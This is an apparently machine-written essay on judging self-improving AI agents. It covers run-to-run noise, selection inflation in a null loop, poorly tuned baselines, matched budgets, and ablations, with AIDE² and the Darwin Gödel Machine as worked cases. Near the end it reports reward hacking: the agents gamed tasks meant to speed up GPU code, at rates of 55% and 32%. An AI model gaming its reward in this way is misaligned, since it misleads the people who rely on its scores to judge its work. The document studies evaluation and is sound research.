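Extra tests of a finished agent reduce only the variation from the search and the grading, not the variation between loop runs. Suppose the standard deviations are 4 points for the loop, 3 for the search and 1 for the grading. A team that runs the loop once and tests the final agent three times will calculate a standard error of about 1.8 points. But if it repeated the whole experiment, its results would have a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. With 100 tests of that agent, the calculated error falls to 0.3 points, but the standard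 deviation across repeated experiments falls only to 4.0. Five loop runs with one test each would reduce that standard deviation to 2.3.

The narrow error bars in AIDE²'s outside tests therefore apply to the agents that Weco tested and don't show how good an agent another eight-day run would produce. Many papers have the same limitation. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 46 included some estimate of uncertainty for the main result, but only 23 included more than one loop run. So in at least half of those 46 studies, the estimate cannot include variation between loop runs.

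### A loop in which nothing improves

Even a large rise in the development score may come from chance, because an improvement loop selects for high scores. To see how much selection alone can raise the score, Chen and colleagues analyse a null loop, in which every proposal has the same true performance as the starting system and scores differ only because of random noise. The loop scores the starting system once, then scores *N* proposals and keeps each one that beats the best score so far.

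The expected number of accepted changes follows from symmetry. After the first proposal, the loop has seen two scores, and either is equally likely to be the higher, so the loop accepts the proposal with probability 1/2. The second proposal has to be the highest of three scores, which has probability 1/3. Proposal number *i* has to be the highest of *i* + 1 scores. The expected number of acceptances is therefore

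1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/(*N* + 1)

For *N* = 99, this comes to 4.2. The result doesn't depend on how large the noise is, because only the ranking of the scores matters.

The size of the false gain depends on the noise. The final system has the highest of *N* + 1 scores, while the starting score is a single random draw. If the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gain is σ times the expected maximum of *N* + 1 standard normal draws.

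| Worthless proposals | Expected acceptances | Expected false gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6 | 1.89σ |
| 99 | 4.2 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.24σ |

The toy firm's loop made 20 proposals and scored each on 100 programs. If none of the proposed changes had any effect and the noise were 2.7 programs (the figure implied by the browsing agent's inconsistency), the loop would still accept two or three of them, and the measured gain would be about five repairs. On a fresh test, the expected difference between the starting agent and the final agent would be zero.

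Real loops violate these assumptions in several ways. Most proposals are probably worse than the current version, which makes false acceptances rarer. A loop may also require a minimum margin before it accepts a change, or set a limit on false acceptances in advance, as in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026). Errors may be correlated because every version faces the same tasks. Chen and colleagues point out that a null loop would accept nothing if the errors were perfectly correlated. On the other hand, some versions may have noisier scores, and a loop that keeps the highest score is more likely to keep those versions.

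The formula still gives an upper bound when some proposals are real improvements, because the luck in the selected score cannot exceed that of the luckiest score in the run. If every score has independent noise of the same size, selection adds at most 2.51σ on average to the selected score in a run with 99 proposals, however good or bad they are.

### Could selection explain AIDE²'s rise?

AIDE²'s main run made 99 proposals and accepted seven, and the other two runs accepted two and four. A null loop, in which nothing improves, would accept seven or more of 99 proposals about 11% of the time and two or fewer about 19% of the time. If all three runs made 99 proposals, three null loops would together accept 12.6 changes on average, compared with AIDE²'s 13. Srikanth and colleagues offer the seven acceptances as evidence of a sustained trend, but we can't distinguish AIDE² from a null loop by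 the number of acceptances.

The timing of the acceptances is a little more informative. In a null loop, each new record is harder to set than the last, and half of the expected acceptances come within the first 11 proposals. Five of the main run's seven acceptances came at step 28 or later, where a null loop would average 1.3. But choosing the cut-off after seeing the data makes this gap look more impressive than it is. The main run had two acceptances after the halfway point, against an expected 0.7, which is unremarkable.

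The size of the gain is a stronger argument against pure luck. The private grade rose by 0.075, from 0.703 to 0.778. For selection alone to produce a gain that large on average, the standard deviation of a single grade would have to be 0.075 / 2.51, or about 0.03.

Srikanth and colleagues do not report this standard deviation, but they call differences of about 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs, which suggests that the noise is larger than these differences. MLE-Bench is another rough guide because its scores also lie between 0 and 1 and are averages over many machine-learning tasks. Its standard errors for the four agents range from 0.005 to 0.011. If the private grade is about as noisy, selection could account for at most 0.013 to 0.028 of the rise on average, or roughly a sixth to a third. The true figure could be higher if the selection tasks resemble the weather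 task, on which the starting agent's results varied enormously.

Selection also makes the comparison with Weco's human-engineered agent unfair on this measure. That agent scored 0.749, which is 0.029 below the final agent, but only the final agent was chosen for having the best of 100 grades. With grading noise of 0.01, selection could account for up to 0.025 of the difference. Grading both agents again with new seeds would remove this advantage and take far less compute than another loop run.

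Luck in selection is not a credible explanation for the results on the outside benchmarks. A lucky private grade does not raise an agent's expected score there, so the expected gain under the null loop is zero. The final agent is almost certainly better than the one Weco started with. Its lead was about seven times the standard error of the difference on ALE-Bench, and more than three times on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench.

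It is uncertain how good an agent the loop usually produces, because the outside tests covered only the run with the most acceptances. If Srikanth and colleagues chose that run because its grade was highest, they added a second layer of selection. The best of three draws from the same normal distribution is, on average, 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The agent from such a run could be excellent and still make the method look better than it is. Srikanth and colleagues also warn about noise within a run: all later proposals build on a falsely accepted rewrite, so one bad comparison can derail the rest of the search.

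### Winners that shrink when retested

Several teams have measured this inflation directly. *Third Eye* (2026) compares the score that led to a candidate's selection with a separate measure of its performance. With one candidate there was no inflation, and with three it averaged 2.09 percentage points, though this estimate comes from only eight starting systems. If the three candidates were equally good, then under the normal model, noise of about 2.5 points would produce that much inflation. That level of noise is plausible for a small benchmark.

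The same effect appeared in Athanor, a system that automates research on the later stages of model training. Its developers retested their best candidates with new seeds. Chen and colleagues report that the first score was higher than the average of the later ones in 19 of 23 cases, so the candidates had ranked as best partly because their first test went well. If first scores were equally likely to fall above or below the later average, a split this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time.

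Chen and Feng (2026), in *MedForge-RSI*, found the same problem between whole loop runs. Their system writes its own analysis tools and notes to help a model detect fake medical images. They tried 49 configurations, each for 20 rounds. The best result from a single run often failed to hold up when the system learned from a different stream of images. Some design choices still helped across seeds, such as checking each self-written tool's readings against images known to be real or fake. Even if all 49 configurations were equally good, the best score would lie about 2.2 standard deviations above the average by chance, so the top result in a table this size needs a repeat before anyone relies on it.

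Chen and Feng found these failures because they repeated their runs. A team that stopped after the first run would have had a higher number to publish and no evidence of the failures.

### How many loop runs are enough?

The answer depends on how large the real difference is compared with the variation between runs. Suppose a team compares two improvement methods with an ordinary two-sided *t*-test and a significance threshold of 0.05. The table shows how large the true difference has to be for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power).

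| Loop runs per method | Smallest difference with 80% power, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 17 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 0.5 |

With three runs per method, a true difference of one standard deviation would produce a significant result only about one time in six, so a null result is weak evidence that the methods perform equally well. A significant result will usually exaggerate the difference, because with so few runs only a large observed gap can reach significance. AIDE² tested a discovered agent as the improver with three runs on each side, so the test could have missed a sizeable advantage for either agent.

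A better experiment on the web-browsing agents would be affordable. The *p*-value from six runs implies that overall WebArena scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so detecting a gain of 1.4 points with 80% power would take about a dozen runs of each agent. At about $25 per run, the comparison would cost roughly $600, plus a little for writing and reading the memories. AIDE² would be harder to test this way because its main run took eight days. Doing 17 such runs for each of two methods would add up to 272 days of running time, although a team with enough money could do many of them at once.

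Large effects need far fewer runs. *MedicalRSI* (2026) reports three complete training runs of a system that improves both a medical agent's model and its harness. The runs scored 85.1%, 81.1% and 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The strongest baseline, a model trained by reinforcement learning, scored 62.8%, so even the worst run was 18 points ahead. If the baseline varies between runs about as much as the system does, the average difference is nearly eight standard deviations, and three runs are enough to rule out luck.

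## Does the gain survive a well-tuned baseline with the same budget?

Luck cannot explain an 18-point lead like the medical agent's, but a weak baseline could. Every machine-learning method has hyperparameters, which are settings people choose before training starts. One is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Good values are hard to predict, so researchers find them by trial and error. They try many values for a new method over months of work, but often run the older method with its default values or copy its score from an earlier paper.

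This difference in effort can create a gain on its own. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each method's score varies with its settings, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers try one setting for the old method and keep the best of 50 for the new one, the new method will score 4.5 points higher on average. The gain will persist on new seeds and held-out tasks because the chosen settings really are better, and it will disappear only when somebody tunes the old method just as hard.

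### What happened when researchers tuned the old methods

By 2017, several new kinds of neural network had beaten the LSTM, a design from 1997, at predicting text. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used an automatic tuner to choose settings for the LSTM and two newer designs, one of which had come from an automated search. The table gives their results for models of similar size on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

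| Design | Perplexity published earlier | Perplexity after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

After tuning, the LSTM, the oldest design, performed best. Tuning improved it by more than 10 points but improved the recurrent highway network by only about 3, probably because that network's developers had already tuned it. Melis and colleagues call such uneven tuning "nearly unavoidable during model development". They could not rule out that their own set-up favoured LSTMs. Tuning this thoroughly took thousands of trials, which helps explain why few people had done it.

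Even a fair comparison can depend on how much tuning each method gets. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven versions of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They tried 100 random settings for each version on four sets of images, and no version was consistently better than one from the paper that introduced GANs. The version that did best on celebrity faces did worst on handwritten digits. A "bad" version with a large tuning budget could also beat a "good" one with a small budget. Lucic and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the range of results to expect from a given budget, not just the best score.

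Automated architecture search is closer to self-improvement, since a program designs the neural network. Its developers did compare it with random search, but on the Penn Treebank one team tried only a single random design and another tried only eight. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search the same two days of processor time as DARTS, a leading method, and stopped unpromising designs early, which let them try more than 300. The best design had a perplexity of 56.4 (lower is better), compared with 59.4 for the earlier random baseline and 55.7 for DARTS. This reduced the advantage of DARTS from 3.7 points to 0.7.

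Li and Talwalkar also built a more efficient random search, which reached a perplexity of 55.5. A second run with different seeds reached a worse 56.5, so the first result doesn't show that this search was better than DARTS. On a set of small photographs, DARTS was slightly better. The best published perplexity in their comparison was 54.4, from a human-designed network, although it used an extra component that the searches didn't use.

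Copying a rival's score from an old paper can hide other differences. Metric learning trains a network to recognise which images are similar, and papers in the field often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of decade-old methods. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that the real improvements were "marginal at best". One widely cited paper from 2017 used a newer underlying network than its rivals. Before any training for the task, that network scored 48.7% on a set of bird photographs, compared with 41.1% for the rivals' network. Most papers also tuned their methods on the test images. When Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and kept the test images out of the tuning, most methods performed about equally well.

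### Claimed speed-ups in language-model training

Poorly tuned baselines can still inflate reported gains. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters, and most developers of large language models use one called AdamW. Many papers claim that a new optimizer trains models 1.4 to 2 times faster. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that much of this speedup came from comparing the new optimizers with a poorly tuned AdamW recipe. On a small model, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

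Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten rival optimizers in the same way. They changed one setting at a time, kept each change that improved the model by more than a small threshold, and stopped when no change did. They measured speed-up by comparing how much text AdamW and each rival needed to reach the same quality of prediction. After tuning, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the speed-up was smaller for larger models.

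Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair. One setting, weight decay, works best at about 0.1 for AdamW but at about 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer. A researcher who fixes it at 0.1 for both will think Lion is worse than it is.

Still, several of the new optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on smaller models. Soap's developers had tuned AdamW separately before claiming a speed-up of 1.4, and Wen and colleagues found that this was the most accurate of the speed-up claims.

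### Simple rivals to code evolution

The same test is now available for code evolution, in which a language model writes new versions of a program and the system uses their scores to decide which versions the model should build on. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this with an agent's own code. More often, the program solves an outside problem, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, a similar system that is open source.

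Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared such systems with two much simpler methods. Random sampling gives a language model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling has the model write a batch of programs, then shows it a few of those that ran, chosen at random regardless of score, and has it write another batch. The table shows how often each simple method matched or beat the specialised system.

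| Task | Budget for each method | Specialised system | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 problems | 6 of 9 problems |
| Programming contests with long optimization problems (ALE-Bench) | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 problems | 8 of 10 problems |
| Machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench) | 24 hours per contest | AIDE | 2 of 10 contests | 6 of 10 contests |
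| Designing harnesses for mathematics questions | 50 to 90 harness tests | ShinkaEvolve and ADAS | About equal to ShinkaEvolve | Not tested |

These results support the word "competitive" in the title better than they would support "superior". If sequential sampling and AIDE were equally good, sequential sampling would still win at least six of ten comparisons about 38% of the time. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem because of the cost. They did not handicap it, though, since they tuned some of its settings for those problems after finding that the defaults were not competitive, and one of its developers helped with the runs.

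Random sampling did badly in the machine-learning contests, so a good model and many attempts are not always enough. Programs for these contests almost never ran correctly at first, so Gideoni and colleagues had to add a debugging step to both simple methods. The result for AIDE is also relevant to AIDE², whose starting agent was a stripped-down version of AIDE. If sequential sampling can match AIDE, it would be a useful baseline for the agents that AIDE² discovered.

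Human input often mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre. It found its best known packing in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same hints made both simple methods worse. Comparing systems that each use their own prompt therefore partly measures the effect of the prompts.

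How people formulated a problem had an even larger effect. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound for one inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested matched this. After the researchers rewrote the problem so that a program could search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482.

### How noisy tests picked poor harnesses

The harness experiment is the closest to self-improvement. A strong model designed harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-4.1-nano, which answered questions from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Each search method tested its harnesses three times on the 30 questions from 2024 and kept the best one. Gideoni and colleagues then tested the chosen harnesses on the questions from 2025.

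The hand-made baseline was a majority vote, which meant asking the model the same question five or ten times and giving the most common answer. It beat every harness the searches picked. The picked harnesses scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones. The majority vote dropped only about five points, presumably because the 2025 questions were harder.

Picking the best of many noisy scores can account for most of the difference. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that each question needs about 60 repetitions to bring the standard deviation of a harness's score down to half a point. With three repetitions, the standard deviation is about 2.2 points. The best-scoring of 50 equally good harnesses would then seem about five points better than it is.

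When the researchers retested the chosen harnesses with ten repetitions, random sampling's apparent lead over ShinkaEvolve disappeared. They also tried retesting the top fifth of the harnesses more thoroughly before choosing one, which took little extra computation. With this change, random sampling found a harness, but it was only about as good as a simple majority vote over ten answers. The comparison is fair because every harness could call the model up to ten times per question.

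### What to compare a loop with

Suppose the toy firm's final agent repairs 57 held-out programs and the original agent repairs 50. The final agent has a longer memory and more retries, so it costs 60 cents per program instead of 30. The firm now runs the original agent twice on each program, which also costs 60 cents, and submits whichever repair passes more of the tests supplied with the program. The second run repairs seven programs that the first missed, and the supplied tests correctly identify those repairs, so the original agent also scores 57. The final agent has no lead at equal cost, and the firm could have saved the $500 it spent on the loop.

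An effect of this size is realistic. In the experiments on memory, the web-browsing agent solved over 10 percentage points more of its tasks in at least one of three attempts than in an average single attempt. Repetition could add that much if the agent could reliably tell which attempt had worked. Without such a check, repeated sampling is a much weaker baseline.

A paper may need several comparisons because each answers a different question. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring what the same compute would have achieved without recursion, for example through repeated sampling or an improver that never changes.

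| Comparator | What it gets | What the loop shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| The starting agent | One ordinary run per task | The final agent is better, though it may also cost more |
| Repeated sampling from the starting agent | As many attempts as the same budget buys | The gain is more than the effect of extra spending |
| A fixed improver | The same number of proposals | Changing the improver during the run was worthwhile |
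| An expert | The same working time, with the same models and computers | The loop can outperform skilled labour on this task |

Comparing the loop with a fixed improver is useful only if the loop changes its improver. The loop in AIDE²'s main run did not, so the two would be identical. *Hyperagents* came closer to this comparison by testing its editable improvers against a hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, which they did not clearly beat.

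Few papers give a human expert as much time as the AI system. Weco's engineers had two years to build the agent that AIDE² competed with, whereas AIDE²'s main run lasted eight days. For a fair comparison, the expert also needs the same tools. A coding agent lets an expert try far more ideas in a day, and by 2026 few researchers at AI companies work without one.

### Why equal proposals can be unequal budgets

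The easiest way to match the budgets of two loops is to give them the same number of proposals, but some proposals take much more computation than others. One may change a single line, and another may rewrite the whole program after reading a long history. Suppose two improvers make 20 proposals each, and the first uses 5,000 tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write) per proposal while the second uses 50,000. If the second improver wins, the reason may be that it used ten times as many tokens, not that its method is better.

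On ALE-Bench, every method could write 50 programs, but ShinkaEvolve sometimes edits only part of a file, while the simple methods always write a complete one. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that this may have put ShinkaEvolve at a disadvantage. On the mathematical problems, they matched the methods by money spent, and the simple methods did less well against ShinkaEvolve than on ALE-Bench.

The price of a proposal can vary even within one system. ShinkaEvolve's developers spent about $12 on a run of 150 generations, or roughly 12 generations per dollar. Gideoni and colleagues limited how long the model could think and got 25 to 40 generations per dollar. Two runs with the same number of generations can therefore have different budgets in dollars.

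Testing can also cost more than proposing, as in harness design, where writing a harness costs very little but a typical test costs $1 to $10. ADAS ran for 30 generations but could retest a harness after fixing a bug, so it might use up to 90 tests, while random sampling had 50. Counting only generations would make ADAS's budget look like the smaller one.

Tokens also don't measure computing power exactly. Wen and colleagues compared optimizers mainly by how much text they needed, but some of the new ones do more calculation per step. Good programming can keep this overhead below 10%. An overhead of that size hardly matters if AdamW needs 1.4 times as much text as the new optimizer, but it could cancel most of a 1.1-times speed-up.

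Elapsed time also matters. On the mathematical problems, the simple methods took one to three hours because many of their programs could run at once, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. The budget to match is whichever one limits the people who would use the method. A company in a hurry may prefer a method that costs more but finishes sooner, while one that has run out of processors will care more about computing power. It is best to report tokens, computing time, money and elapsed time together, so that readers can redo the comparison when prices change.

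None of these measures includes the human work done beforehand. The expert hints in ShinkaEvolve's prompt add almost no tokens, but somebody had to know what to write. Building a careful test or choosing a good formulation also takes human knowledge that these measures leave out.

### When matching an expert is enough

A loop that only matches an expert can still matter if it costs less. Suppose an engineer would need 40 hours, at $100 an hour, to make some training code 5% faster, and a loop achieves the same 5% over a weekend for $500. The engineer could have found the same gain, but the loop costs an eighth as much, so the company can also use it on small projects that nobody would have tuned by hand. For a forecast of research automation, this counts as progress, even if the improver never gets any better.

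The tuning studies support this reply. Choosing a better learning rate for AdamW sped up training more than replacing a well-tuned AdamW with any of the ten rival optimizers did. An agent that reliably found such oversights would have helped someone using the poor recipe more than a new optimizer would. Critics who dismissed Karpathy's autoresearch as automatic tuning may have been right about much of what it did, but automatic tuning can be valuable.

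The argument has two limits. First, older software can already do some of this work. Melis and colleagues searched a fixed list of settings using a tuner with no language model, so an agent that only adjusts settings should have to beat such a tuner on cost. Second, the gain from correcting neglected settings comes only once. A company that already tunes its code thoroughly has less to gain, and a second pass over the same code will usually find less than the first.

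The claim that a run was unattended also needs checking. If the engineer spends 35 hours writing the tests, choosing the task and fixing the loop when it breaks, the $500 run has saved only five hours of work, which is worth no more than the run cost. But if the same set-up then serves a hundred projects, the engineer's time averages about 20 minutes per project.

The success of the simple methods therefore only partly supports doubts that AI can automate research. Sequential sampling matched or slightly beat AlphaEvolve's published bounds on four of the nine mathematical problems, at a cost of $20 per problem. It fell far short on another, finding an arrangement of 438 spheres where AlphaEvolve had found one of 593. Where it succeeded, most of the ability must have come from the language model, because the method adds so little. That is a reason to give elaborate loops less credit, but also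 to expect a stronger model to do better without one.

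## Can ablations show what caused the gain?

A better model, a better harness, a larger budget or a helpful engineer can each raise an agent's score. Researchers usually try to divide the credit with an ablation. For a harness with parts A, B and C, the estimated effect of A is

(score with A, B and C) − (score with B and C only)

This ablation measures how much performance the finished system would lose without A. That loss equals A's share of the gain only if A improves performance by the same amount whatever else the harness contains.

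Machine learning researchers have long credited gains to the wrong component. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that researchers often propose many changes without proper ablations, when sometimes only one change produced the improvement. Among other examples, they cited Melis and colleagues, who found that better tuning explained gains credited to new network designs. But they also wrote that ablation is "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method", and that studying a system's errors can be informative too.

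### Four ways an ablation can mislead

Parts of a harness often depend on each other. In the toy loop, deleting the test-writing instruction cut held-out repairs from 57 to 51. Deleting the new retry rule might cut them to 52, because retrying helps most when a test shows that the first attempt failed. The two drops would then add up to 11 repairs, although the whole gain was seven.

Parts can also duplicate each other, so that each looks useless when it alone is removed. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested two additions to the harness of an office-work agent, called "skills" and "meta", separately and together. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent completed almost no tasks without either addition. Skills alone raised the share of tasks completed by 47 percentage points, meta alone by 54, and both together by only about 50. Removing meta from the full harness would therefore lower the share by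 about 3 points, and removing skills would raise it by about 4.

Self-improvement loops make such interactions likely because they accept each change based on how well it works with the earlier ones. *DarwinX* (2026) describes a loop that raised an agent's score on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark from 75.5% to 83.2%. The loop added seven skills, all of which make the agent check its work. The researchers call their account of the gain "exploratory" because the loop had selected the skills together. The order of additions can also matter. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) added search components one at a time under a fixed budget of attempts. The benefits did not transfer reliably between combinations of model and problem, and some later additions reversed earlier gains.

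A second problem is that when a component is removed, the rest of the system keeps settings that suited the full version. A component's value can depend heavily on the rest of the system. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 published variants of the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, in one codebase and trained them with largely the same settings. Most did not help, and those that did were mainly small changes, changes that added parameters or computing time, or changes first developed in that codebase.

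Poor tuning could have caused some of these failures, so Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. Its prediction error fell from 2.40 to 2.265, which closed about 60% of the gap to the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. The first comparison had therefore overstated the variant's disadvantage, but the variant still did worse. Only two of the 25 configurations beat the original settings, and both used fewer repeated steps and a slightly larger model, so the improvement didn't come from changing the learning rate alone.

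The pattern has persisted with newer changes. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 of them in a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Only two gave improvements that were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and training a 3-billion-parameter model with one of those two failed on all three seeds. Zhao and colleagues did not tune each change separately, so some of the others may do better with their own settings.

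Third, deleting a part can change how much the system spends. If an agent has a fixed dollar budget, deleting its memory makes each prompt cheaper and buys more attempts. The ablation then measures the loss of the memory minus the benefit of the extra attempts. If an agent has no such budget, deleting its retry rule makes it spend less on every task, so the ablation measures the loss of the rule plus the harm from lower spending.

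Many ablations run each version of the system only once. The effect of a single component is usually smaller than the total gain, so noise can hide it more easily. If scores from complete loop runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 5.7. A component worth 3 points would then appear harmful about 30% of the time.

### Crossing two models with two harnesses

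The Darwin Gödel Machine gives a real example of an interaction. Zhang and colleagues developed a harness for the Polyglot coding benchmark using OpenAI's o3-mini, then tested it with other models. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| | Starting harness | Discovered harness | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 points |
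| Gain from the model | 21.4 points | 6.1 points | |

Suppose a company replaces o3-mini and the starting harness with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the discovered harness, and its score rises by 22.6 points. Putting the old harness back would lower the score by 1.2 points, and putting the old model back instead would lower it by 6.1. These two ablations account for only 7.3 of the 22.6 points. If the company had instead added each improvement separately to the old system, the two gains would have totaled 37.9 points.

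The discrepancy comes from the interaction, which is the gain from both changes minus the gains from each one alone:

22.6 − 16.5 − 21.4 = −15.3

The negative sign means the improvements largely substitute for each other, but on SWE-bench they reinforce each other. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered the SWE-bench score by 1 point in the starting harness but raised it by 9.5 points in the discovered harness. Switching from the starting harness to the discovered one added 30 points with the older model and 40.5 with the newer one.

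Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over to other models. The SWE-bench results support this, since that harness also raised o3-mini's score from 23% to 33%. The Polyglot results are weak evidence for it, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only 1.3 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 1.2, which could easily be noise.

With more models and harnesses, researchers can divide the variation systematically. *MedicalHarness* (2026) runs every model in every harness with every seed, and splits each score as follows:

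score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The harness effect is an average over models. In the Polyglot example, the discovered harness adds 8.9 points on average, but neither model improved by that amount. *MedicalHarness* reports the interaction separately but also includes it in the "harness share" of the variation. This overstates the harness's contribution, because the interaction depends as much on the model as on the harness.

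Evidence from coding leaderboards suggests that the model usually matters more than the harness. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed two leaderboards and found that the choice of model had a far larger effect, although the effect of each choice depended partly on the other. Leaderboards often omit details such as the harness version and the number of attempts, and differences in these may explain some of the apparent interaction. Running every new model in one simple reference harness would allow cleaner comparisons.

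Harness gains may also shrink as models improve. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), SWE-bench scores ranged across harnesses from 33.6% to 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. A harness of about 100 lines of code reached 76.8%. The two ranges cover different sets of harnesses, so they don't measure the shrinkage exactly.

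### What the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations establish

The main ablations of the Darwin Gödel Machine change the loop rather than the finished agent. In one arm, the starting agent makes every change, so the agent doing the editing never improves. In another, the loop has no archive and always edits the latest agent that can still edit code. A third arm keeps the archive but always edits the best-scoring agent.

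| Arm | SWE-bench | Polyglot, tasks that guided the search |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Archive, but always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These scores come from one run per arm. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues also report three runs of the full system on Polyglot, which averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The run in the table was therefore not unusually lucky. If runs with a fixed improver vary by the same amount, the difference between 28% and the three-run average has a *p*-value of about 0.04. That is moderate evidence that letting the improver change helped on Polyglot. There are no repeated runs for SWE-bench.

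Even with a fixed improver, the loop achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. More than half of the improvement therefore did not depend on the system modifying its own improver. The remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot could have come from better ideas or from fewer broken edits. Over 80 rounds on SWE-bench, the full run produced 41 agents that could still edit code, compared with 26 in the fixed-improver run, so the full system had more candidates to choose from. Running the fixed improver until it also produced 41 working agents would help separate the two explanations. To show directly that a later agent is a better improver, Zhang and colleagues would need a same-start test.

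The arm without an archive is a harsh comparison because it removes both the collection of old agents and the ability to return to a good agent after a bad edit. The third arm restores that ability with a simple rule that always builds on the best agent. It scores 16.7 points higher than the arm without an archive on SWE-bench and 16 points higher on Polyglot, which is about two-thirds of the archive's apparent benefit. Exploring lower-scoring agents may explain the rest, but this estimate again depends on single runs.

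The arms also had unequal budgets. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive or with a fixed improver cost about $10,000. Some of the difference comes from success, since working agents go on to longer tests and better agents often cost more to run. Still, the fixed-improver loop could have run twice for the same money. Keeping the better of two runs adds 0.56 standard deviations on average, so closing the 11-point gap this way would require a standard deviation of almost 20 points between SWE-bench runs. Unequal spending is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. Repeating the arms on Polyglot would have been much cheaper, because testing an agent on 60 tasks costs about $5 there and $350 on SWE-bench.

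### Which parts of AIDE²'s final agent matter?

Each of AIDE²'s seven accepted rewrites came with a rise in the private grade, but those rises can't replace an ablation. Selection inflates them, and a later rewrite may have made an earlier one redundant. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that some components may be unused leftovers.

Srikanth and colleagues did find one leftover rule in the final agent. It is meant to stop the agent from submitting a solution that scored well by luck, and it penalizes each candidate according to its distance from the median of the top candidates. When they replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose, because the penalty left the candidates in the same order. Someone who only read the code might have credited this rule with making the agent more robust.

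Other components work only under certain conditions. The agent adds recent error messages to its prompts only if at least 15% of its candidate solutions have bugs. This feature would appear useless in an ablation on tasks with few bugs, even though it might be essential on harder programming tasks.

The repaired scoring script needs a different test, because the repair could raise the grade of any agent that uses the script. Regrading the starting agent with the repaired script would show how much of the rise in the private grade came from the repair.

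The two largest changes, the new search strategy and the shorter prompts, also affect each other through the budget. When Srikanth and colleagues compared the old and new harnesses with three models on ALE-Bench, 48 of the old harness's 300 runs stopped early because the prompts had become too long. Some of the new harness's advantage may therefore come from finishing its runs. Two hybrid agents, one with the new search and the old prompts and the other with the old search and the new prompts, would help separate their effects. Testing both agents on ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2 at the original budgets would cost at most about $1,750 and would not require another run of the loop.

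The same approach could show why the final agent cheats less. On tasks to speed up GPU code, the starting agent's reward hacking rate was 55% and the final agent's was 32%. Srikanth and colleagues have not traced the fall to particular rewrites. One possible cause is a sentence in the final agent's prompts that reminds the model that its score will depend on hidden data. Adding only that sentence to the starting agent would be an easy way to test this.

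### Causes that are present in every arm

An ablation can measure only the effects of what differs between its arms. In every arm of the Darwin Gödel Machine, OpenAI's o1 model read the failure logs and suggested the next feature, following a human-written prompt. The prompt included the hidden tests for the failed task and design advice, such as making tools general enough for any code repository. Zhang and colleagues inspected the agents' changes and found no sign of memorized tests, but their ablations don't measure how much the advice or the tests contributed.

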